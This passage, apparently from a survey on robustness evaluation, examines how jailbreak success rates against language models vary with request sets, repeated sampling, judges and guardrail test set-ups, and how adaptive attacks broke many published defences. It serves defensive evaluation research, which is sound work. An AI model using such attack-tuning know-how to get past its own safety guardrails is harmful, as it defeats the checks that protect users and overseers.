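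## Tests of guardrails and jailbreak defences for language models

The attacks described so far try to change a label, which a tester can compare with the correct one. A language model writes free text, so there is no label to compare. A jailbreak is an attack on the model's safety training, and it succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer to a request it should refuse. Developers can train the model to refuse more reliably or add a guardrail, a separate program that checks requests and blocks harmful ones.

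Papers usually report attack success rates, so lower numbers are better for the defence. The rate normally covers every request in the test, including any that the model would have answered without an attack. It also depends on the choice of harmful requests, the length of the answers, the number of attempts at each request, and the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful.

### Requests and answer length

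In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work on automated jailbreaks. They also found that the length of the model's answers, which nobody had standardised, could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. Many papers at the time counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. A longer answer has more room for such a phrase, so an attack could look weaker because the tester let the model write more. HarmBench fixed the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaced phrase matching with trained classifiers.

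HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text only, but many papers use far fewer. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists papers that tested on 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, and notes that many papers include little explanation of how the requests were chosen. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 42% to 58%. A ten-point gap between two defences tested on sets of that size could be due to chance. A defence can also look better than it is if its training data resemble the test requests.

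Some requests in these sets aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests from an earlier benchmark, where models had answered between 31% and 52% of requests without any attack. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules. A defence that blocks the other nine lowers its attack success rate by refusing questions that may be acceptable.

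Small details of the model's set-up can also change an attack's success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of message format, filtering and numerical precision, and got success rates from 71% to 85%. When they removed the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the rate dropped to 47%.

### The number of attempts

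Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. Most papers count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a defence cuts the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 10% to 1% for every request, and that attempts are independent. With one attempt per request, the defence lowers the attack success rate by 9 percentage points. With 50 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 99.5% to 39.5%, a drop of 60 points. With 392 attempts, it falls from nearly 100% to 98%, and the defence looks almost useless.

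Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival's. The new attack had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one, so the difference in scores is weak evidence of which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also showed that repeated sampling can produce harmful answers without an attack. In the earlier benchmark, Llama 2 7B answered 31% of the 160 requests without an attack, based on one answer to each. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unmodified request, with more randomness in the model's word choice, and at least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. They used a different judge, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. But most of the attacks in the earlier benchmark scored below 60% on this model, even with about 50 attempts each.

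The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on Vicuna 7B. One scored 32% with a single answer per request, and the other scored 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five answers, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. This change also removed most of the second attack's starting points, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

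### The judge

Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B the same 50 unmodified requests 100 times each. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any answer as harmful. With 100 per request, the success rate was 100% under phrase matching, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under Qwen3, a language model with written scoring instructions. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Phrase matching counted incoherent answers as successes because they contained no refusal.

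The choice of judge affected the ranking of attacks even more. One attack ranked first of eight when phrase matching was the judge, with a 96.0% success rate, and last when Qwen3 was the judge, with 2.7%.

Judges disagree partly because they measure different things. HarmBench counts a clear attempt to do what the request asks, even if the result wouldn't work, in order to separate a model's willingness from its ability. The instructions that Qwen3 followed come from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark that scores how useful an answer is:

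score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it scored above 0.5. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5, so it counts as a failed attack, though it might well count as a success under HarmBench.

Even rewording the judge's instructions can change a model's measured safety. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-answer rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but some in the middle swapped. GLM-5's rate was higher than Claude Sonnet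 4.6's under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and lower under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

Most of this variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where the rate changed by 39.6 points. No other category changed by more than 5.4 points. HarmBench's own procedure checks whether the model has reproduced the protected text, so it should avoid much of the problem.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with existing human labels on two sets of answers. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores each part, did best, with 92.3% and 95.2% accuracy. JailbreakBench's judge had 85.5% accuracy on the second set, but more than a third of the answers it flagged as successful jailbreaks were ones that people had labelled as failures. Accuracy is a generous measure on that set, because a judge that flagged nothing would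 score 78%.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts are clear.) On a balanced subset, four other judges were on average only slightly better than chance. This was a hard test because it left out every answer that the StrongREJECT judge considered safe, including the plain refusals that most judges handle easily, so the result doesn't mean that judges are wrong half the time in an ordinary test.

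A judge's false alarms distort results more when an attack makes repeated attempts. JADES wrongly marked 3.9% of the failed answers in Mu's second set as successful. If such errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success among 50 failed answers to one request would be 86%. The real figure should be lower, because errors on the same request probably cluster and that set contains no refusals. Even so, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that attacks with many attempts gained a good deal from judges' mistakes.

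Using the same judge for every defence doesn't fully solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result for one attempt per request as

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of other answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two defended models. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the others, the measured success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the others, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, yet the second defence looks 14 points better. The judge's error rates could easily differ in this way if a defence changes how a model writes. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper about a defence for longer conversations, reports results under several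 judges because their verdicts on individual answers were only moderately correlated.

### What a guardrail reads during the test

A test can fix all of these settings and still give a guardrail information it would lack in real use. Many attackers alter a harmful request to make its purpose harder to recognise. The tester has both versions and can wrongly give the guardrail the original. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters.

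One test placed WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two open models, InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B. It used 100 HarmBench requests and two published attacks, called A and B here. WildGuard read the altered request in one version of the test, as it would in real use, and the original request in the other. In both versions, any request that WildGuard let through reached the model in its altered form. The attack, requests, model, guardrail and judge also stayed the same.

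The researchers ran the same comparison on SemanticSmooth, which rewrites the request in several ways, collects the model's answers and takes a majority vote. The method is related to the randomised smoothing used in SAFER. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model and attack | No defence | WildGuard, altered request | WildGuard, original request | SemanticSmooth, altered request | SemanticSmooth, original request |
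|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, A | 57% | 48% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| InternVL3, B | 39% | 25% | 1% | 30% | 33% |
| Pixtral, A | 60% | 44% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Pixtral, B | 51% | 31% | 1% | 47% | 49% |

WildGuard cut attack success by 9 to 20 points when it screened the altered requests, which is the realistic setup, and by 38 to 59 points when it screened the originals. The reduction in the realistic setup was statistically significant in three of the four tests, so WildGuard does help, but screening the originals overstated its benefit by a factor of roughly three to six.

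The ranking also changes. Under attack A, WildGuard appears slightly better than SemanticSmooth with the original requests, but with the altered requests SemanticSmooth leads by 46 points on InternVL3 and 42 on Pixtral. Under attack B, WildGuard stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 32 points to 5 on InternVL3 and from 48 to 16 on Pixtral. SemanticSmooth's scores hardly change because it uses the original request only to choose among finished answers.

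A third defence, ECSO, has the model check its own answer and write a new one if the first seems harmful. Given the original requests, it cut attack success by 8 to 38 points, and three of the four reductions were significant. Given the altered requests, the results ranged from a 7-point reduction to a 4-point increase, none of them significant. (The inputs for ECSO differed slightly from those in the table, so its scores have their own baselines.)

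Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the original request would help ECSO mainly by making harmful answers easier to detect. They tested this by giving the request to one step at a time. Giving it to the harm check made no significant difference, but giving it to the step that writes the new answer lowered attack success under attack A from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral. ECSO did better because the model now received a plain harmful request, which it could recognise and refuse.

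### Who produced the refusals

A model behind a guardrail can still refuse requests itself, and a combined refusal rate doesn't separate the two. WildGuard replaces the model's answer with a fixed message whenever it blocks a request, so Zhang and colleagues could count its blocks exactly. They used a judge to count the model's own refusals and calculated

guardrail's share = blocks / (blocks + model's refusals)

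When WildGuard checked the altered requests, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard accounted for 41% to 45% of the requests stopped. When it checked the originals, it blocked 98 and the model refused about one, which raised WildGuard's share to 99%.

The 0% in the paper's title comes from a separate test that put the harmful content in a part of the input WildGuard doesn't receive. WildGuard blocked nothing, and every refusal came from the model. This test changed the attack, so the 0% reflects a real gap in WildGuard's coverage, whereas the 99% comes from a scoring mistake.

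Total refusals can hide such a gap because they include the model's own refusals. On InternVL3, 91 of 100 answers were refusals with WildGuard, compared with all 100 with a guardrail that covers the whole input. WildGuard produced none of the 91, while the other guardrail produced 99 of the 100. The gap was clear on Pixtral, which refuses much less by itself. Attack success there was 60% with no defence, 59% with WildGuard and 2% with the other guardrail.

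The share of requests a guardrail blocks doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. When Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard on 100 unaltered text requests, it blocked all of them for both Pixtral and InternVL3. This cut harmful answers from 45% to zero on Pixtral but only from 5% to zero on InternVL3, which would have refused nearly all of the requests anyway. A fair report therefore also needs the undefended model's score.

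A guardrail comparison also needs a result for harmless requests, the equivalent of a classifier's clean accuracy. WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 78 of 100 harmless requests that a benchmark had selected because they look harmful. Llama Guard 3 blocked only 1 of the ordinary requests and 10 of the harmful-looking ones, but it also caught fewer harmful requests, 81 against WildGuard's 100. A table with only the harmful requests would make WildGuard look clearly better and would leave out how many more harmless requests it blocks.

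### Why a stronger attack would not reveal the mistake

Researchers usually respond to an implausibly good result by attacking the defence harder. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

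Adding attacks normally tightens the upper bound on a defence's worst-case performance, but it could never bring the bound near the true value in a test where WildGuard reads the original request. WildGuard's verdict then doesn't depend on how the attacker altered the request. It blocked 98 of the 100 originals in all four tests, so even a perfect attack that worked by altering those requests could succeed on only two. In real use, attack A had already succeeded on 48 against InternVL3. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack was the same in both versions of their test, and that the benefit changed only because the defence read different text.

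The mistake is easy to make. Zhang and colleagues found that ECSO's reference code has a single field for the request, so it cannot distinguish the original from what the attacker sent. They also checked the code of four other projects and a widely used benchmark, which stores both versions without marking which is which. They found no other published result that the mistake had inflated, so their audit shows a risk but gives little evidence of how often the mistake happens.

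A tester can avoid the problem by storing the two versions in separate, clearly named fields and giving the defence only the version the attacker sent. If a guardrail blocks with a fixed message, the tester can count its blocks by finding that message in the saved answers, without running the model again.

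## Fixed attack suites and attacks adapted to each defence

Many mismatches between papers would disappear if every group ran the same attacks with the same settings. Li and colleagues tried this for text in 2021. By then, researchers working on image classifiers already had a shared attack program that needed no tuning, and a public leaderboard based on it.

### AutoAttack and the combined score

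Croce and Hein (2020) argued in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that many image defences looked strong because their designers had tested them with badly chosen attack settings. Their program, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and fixes all the settings in advance. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, the search used in PGD-K training, that adjust the step size automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's scores.

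The AutoAttack evaluation covered more than 50 models. On 48 of the 49 that had no random component, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. Some rankings also reversed. One defence had a reported accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.0% for ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it scored 36.5% and adversarial training scored 44.0%.

AutoAttack combines the results item by item, as Goodfellow advised, so an image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. For N texts or images, let sᵢₐ be 1 if the model is still right about item i after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

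combined accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ minₐ sᵢₐ

In this invented example, a tester runs TextFooler, BERT-Attack and Charmer against two defences on the same five texts:

| Text | Attacks that break d₁ | Attacks that break d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | TextFooler | All three |
| 3 | BERT-Attack | All three |
| 4 | Charmer | None |
| 5 | None | None |

Defence d₁ scores 80% under each of the three attacks and d₂ scores 60%, so d₁ leads by 20 points in every column of an ordinary results table. But only two of the five texts survive all three attacks under d₁, compared with three under d₂. The combined scores are therefore 40% and 60%, so d₂ is the better defence against anyone who can use all three attacks.

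AutoAttack also has a way around the kind of overconfidence that misled TextFooler. One of its gradient searches maximises

−(l_y − highest other logit) / (l₍₁₎ − l₍₃₎)

where l_y is the correct label's logit and l₍₁₎ and l₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 6, 3 and 0, with the first label correct, this is −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if the model multiplies all its logits by 100. A text attacker could use the same measure on AG News, which has four classes, but not on a two-class film-review task, which has no third logit.

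### Fixed suites for text

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) standardised the altered texts themselves. Its benchmark, AdvGLUE, has 4,978 test examples from 14 attacks and human-written sources, covering sentiment, paraphrase and inference tasks. The word-level attacks, which include TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, searched for errors in BERT and RoBERTa models. Wang and colleagues kept an example only if it fooled all three of their models and changed at most 15% of the words. At least four of five human judges then had to give it the original label.

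This filtering removed about 90% of the successful attacks. The abstract attributes this to changed meanings and confused human judges, but the paper's breakdown shows that between 60% and 80% of the examples failed the automatic checks, mostly because they didn't fool the other models or changed too many words. People rejected roughly half to two-thirds of the rest.

Everyone who uses AdvGLUE gets the same checked examples, which makes tests cheap and removes differences in attack settings. The examples don't respond to the defence under test, however. These are some of the results, in per cent:

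| Model | AdvGLUE average | Examples from TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, undefended | 50.2 | 56.5 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 53.7 | 62.9 |
| DeBERTa, undefended | 60.9 | 65.1 |

On AdvGLUE, FreeLB lowers RoBERTa's score on TextFooler's examples. But when Li and colleagues ran TextFooler directly against the defended model on AG News, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy by 12.5 points. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the models and tasks differ. However, the AdvGLUE scores measure resistance only to transferred examples, which are usually a weaker test than a direct attack.

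*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) standardised the kinds of change instead. It proposed choosing tests by what a model needs to withstand rather than by which attack is popular. Its program, RobTest, covers eight kinds of change, including typos, look-alike characters, synonyms, altered syntax and distracting sentences. RobTest makes at least 100 altered versions of each text at each of several degrees of change, up to 0.6. The degree is the share of characters changed for typos meant as an attack, and the share of words changed for synonyms.

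RobTest reports how many texts survive in every version and, separately, the average share of versions that the model gets right. It then combines the scores θ₁, …, θₙ, ordered from the highest degree of change to the lowest:

V₁ = θ₁ and Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

With β = 0.5, the lowest degree above zero gets half the weight and the next lowest gets a quarter. Chen and colleagues weight small changes more heavily because large ones are more likely to spoil the text. In their human ratings, 94% of successful typo attacks were valid at a degree of 0.1, but only 26% at 0.3. The kind of change mattered just as much, and only 32% of synonym attacks were valid at 0.1.

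Chen and colleagues tested only two sizes of undefended RoBERTa and left defences to future work, so their results cannot be used to rank defences. Neither suite seems to have become the usual test for defences. Two years after AdvGLUE, Chen and colleagues wrote that the field had no accepted standard. In 2025, Bouri and Saoud relied on older attacks such as TextFooler, as did Wang and Lin, and in 2026 DecisionRobust used its own selection of eight attacks.

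### Equal settings, unequal strength

Even a suite that everyone used might not compare defences fairly. Let the gap g(d, c) be A(d, c) − W(d), the amount by which a test overstates a defence's worst-case accuracy. When two defences face the same configuration c,

A(d₁, c) − A(d₂, c) = [W(d₁) − W(d₂)] + [g(d₁, c) − g(d₂, c)]

Using the same attack settings for both defences removes the difference between tests that makes results hard to compare across papers. It does not address the second bracket here, which is zero only if the attack comes equally close to the worst case for both defences.

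The gap can vary a lot between models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a leaderboard built on AutoAttack, reports that the best two attacks on a well-known adversarially trained model differ by only 0.03 points. That model has withstood years of attacks, so its gap is probably small. Another model uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy, and AutoAttack cut this to 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy dropped to 7.4%, so AutoAttack had overstated this model's robustness by at least 11 points.

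As a precaution, Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack print a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack uses only the model's output scores and should rarely do better than attacks with access to the whole model, so such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading. The leaderboard also excludes defences that a standard test cannot evaluate reliably, including any that give random outputs. The same rule would exclude SAFER, RanMASK and Text-CRS from a text leaderboard.

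Adding even a simple component to a defence can change which attack works best. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images at the leaderboard's usual limit on pixel changes. Other attacks work better against a model with such a detector. In text, for example, BERT-Attack is unusually strong against FreeLB++ on AG News.

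### The case for adapting the attack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that running existing attacks with default settings is never enough, even if they are the best available. Those attacks and settings were developed against earlier defences, so they may well work poorly against a new one. A real attacker would study the new defence first, so a tester should consider why it might stop existing attacks and change the attack accordingly. The adapted attack must still respect the threat model, including its limits on the size of edits.

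Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, applied this approach to 13 published defences and broke all of them. One was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer. Tiny changes to an image alter which values are kept, so the model's output changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output at nearby points. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. They may have used a different network from the one on the leaderboard, so the 0.16% isn't strictly comparable with the 7.4%.

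Another defence tried to detect altered images by adding random noise and checking how much the logits moved. Some standard attacks stop just past the boundary between two labels, where noise easily flips the answer back, and others push the model to unusually high confidence. The detector could recognise both patterns. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. After a further adjustment for the noise, every altered image fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. Running the standard attacks for more steps would not necessarily have produced this result, because they were not trying to match the logits of an ordinary image.

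Adaptive attacks have since broken most of a set of published language-model defences too, but there is less direct evidence on how the best settings for one attack differ between defences. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) measured this in reinforcement learning rather than text. Its models control simulated robots, and the attacker distorts what the robot senses to lower its reward. The attackers are themselves trained networks, so their strength depends on training settings.

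Andam and colleagues trained one kind of attacker with 432 configurations against each of six defences. For each defence, they took the strongest 5% of configurations, about 22, and compared these sets using Jaccard similarity:

J = number of configurations in both sets / number in either set

If two sets of 22 configurations shared six, their Jaccard similarity J would be 6/38, or about 0.16. Andam and colleagues found low similarity and concluded that attackers need tuning for each defence.

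If 100 configurations were almost equally strong, chance could decide which of them ranked in the top 22. Low overlap alone therefore doesn't show how much weaker an attack would be if it used a configuration chosen for another defence. Comparing two training runs of the same defence would show how much overlap to expect, and testing the best attack configuration for each defence on the others would measure the drop in attack strength directly.

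Their results with different attack methods make the danger easier to see. These are the rewards that two defended models kept in a simulated walking task, each under the strongest version of three attacks:

| Defence | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |

Advis, Andam and colleagues' own method, has the higher worst result. Without the Robust SARSA attack, PA-ATLA would have led by nearly 1,600. Most of the rewards' standard deviations are above 1,000, so neither lead is precise.

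### How much depends on the attacker

The result of an adaptive test depends on how well the tester designs the attack, as well as on the defence. The designers of most of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already run adaptive tests, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. A paper can therefore truthfully report an adaptive attack and still badly overstate robustness.

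The attacker's skill and effort also affect rankings. If an expert spends a month attacking one defence and an afternoon attacking another, the second may rank higher because it was attacked for less time. Well-known defences attract more attackers, which could make them look worse than obscure ones. Croce and colleagues give a related reason for having a standard test. An earlier website, RobustML, relied entirely on outside researchers to attack the defences it listed, and they didn't do so often enough to keep it comprehensive.

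In early 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. Parts of the work have since become more automatic. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination with one that a program assembles. But a program that selects from existing attacks can miss the kind of insight that defeated the noise detector.

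The complaint about reproducibility applies mainly to the defences that survive. When an adaptive attack succeeds, the attacker can publish the altered texts, and anyone can check that they obey the threat model and fool the classifier. A randomised defence needs repeated checks, because one wrong answer may be bad luck. One of the 13 defences misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. When an attack fails, readers need to know how hard the attacker tried, and few papers give enough detail to tell.

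### One threat model and equal effort

A compromise is to split the attack configuration c into limits m, which come from the threat model and stay fixed, and search choices s, which are tuned for each defence. For text, m would include the allowed edits, similarity thresholds, caps on edits and queries, and whether the attacker sees scores or only labels. The search choices include the order in which to try words, the number of starting points and any rescaling of the logits.

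Every defence gets the same m and the same number of tries, B, at finding a good s:

R(d, m, B) = lowest accuracy under m after B tries at choosing s

Testers would try B search settings on a development set, run the best few on the test set, and count a text as safe only if none of those attacks succeeded on it. They would publish the settings and the value of B so that another group could repeat the work.

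Andam and colleagues' tests come close to this. They ran 2,328 trained attackers against each model, whereas earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200, and ranked the defences by their worst results. Testing six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task. But a smaller search may be enough. In one comparison, 56 randomly chosen configurations came close to the strongest attacks from a full grid, but never beat them.

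The time needed to tune a text attack depends heavily on the defence. Trying fifty search settings on 100 AG News stories each would take a little over five hours against undefended BERT, at the speed Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured for TextFooler. Against SAFER, which uses 100 copies per query, it could take about three weeks.

"Equal effort" can mean equal computing time or an equal number of queries. If each defence gets the same computing time, the attacker can make only a hundredth as many queries to SAFER, so SAFER will look stronger. That is fair if the attacker has a copy of SAFER and must pay to run it. If SAFER runs on a company's servers, the company pays for the computing, and an equal number of queries is the better standard. Papers should state which standard they use and why.

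Even equal attack effort doesn't make results fully comparable, because a defence may be harder to search without being safer. SAFER probably is when it takes a vote. The list of search settings should therefore include known ways around these obstacles, such as label-only searches, averaged scores, rescaled logits and altered texts made to fool an undefended model. It will still miss attacks nobody has thought of. RobustBench handles this sensibly by listing the standard score next to the lowest accuracy anyone has found, and a text leaderboard could do the same.

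Putting equal effort into attacking each defence seems fairer than using identical settings, because the attacks can then target each defence's particular weaknesses. A fixed suite is still worth running first, since a defence that fails it needs no adaptive attack. Croce and Hein offered their fixed suite, AutoAttack, as a minimum test.

### Curves over edit and query budgets

A single score also depends on the limits the tester sets on the attack. Reporting accuracy at several limits avoids having to choose one. Chen and colleagues' results for typos on SST-2 show why this helps. The table gives the share of sentences for which the model classified every altered version correctly when the attacker used the model's scores to choose which words to change.

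| Share of characters changed | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | Lead of the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 73.6% | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 54.3% | 9.3 |
| 0.2 | 29.7% | 36.0% | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 18.8% | 22.4% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 7.2% | −0.1 |

A paper that tested only at 0.5 would miss the clear difference between the models at 0.1. Human raters judged only 6% of successful typo attacks to be still valid at 0.5, which suggests giving more weight to the top of the table.

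A curve can also expose a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues point to a defence that kept some accuracy even when the attacker could make unreasonably large changes to the images. That suggests the attacker missed changes that would have worked, because a strong attacker with so much freedom should fool any model. The same check would work for text. If a classifier still gets 60% of film reviews right when the attacker may replace every word, the attacker has probably missed successful edits at the smaller limits too.

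Comparing curves for different attacks can be just as useful. When Chen and colleagues chose the typos by fixed rules, without using the model's scores, only 13.5% of sentences survived at 0.1 with RoBERTa-base, compared with 45.0% for the score-based attack in the table, so the lower curve is the better guide to worst-case accuracy. The score-based attack did worse despite having more information, probably because the scores confined its search to a few important words.

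A curve over query budgets often costs nothing extra. If the tester records how many queries each successful attack needed, then

A(Q) = clean accuracy − share of texts broken within Q queries

Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 texts right, and an attacker breaks 300 of those within 100 queries and 690 within 2,000. Accuracy under attack is then 62% at the smaller budget and 23% at the larger one. The tester can get both figures from a single run at the larger budget if the attack is a greedy search such as TextFooler's, which proceeds in the same way whatever the budget. The tester must rerun AutoAttack's gradient searches for each budget, because they take larger steps for longer when the budget is larger.

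If the curve is still falling at the last budget, an attacker with a larger budget would do better. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the search may only be stuck. Croce and Hein found that ordinary projected gradient descent often levelled off early while their own version went on to find more errors. Testers should therefore tune the attack before drawing the curve, and plot the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks reached at each budget.
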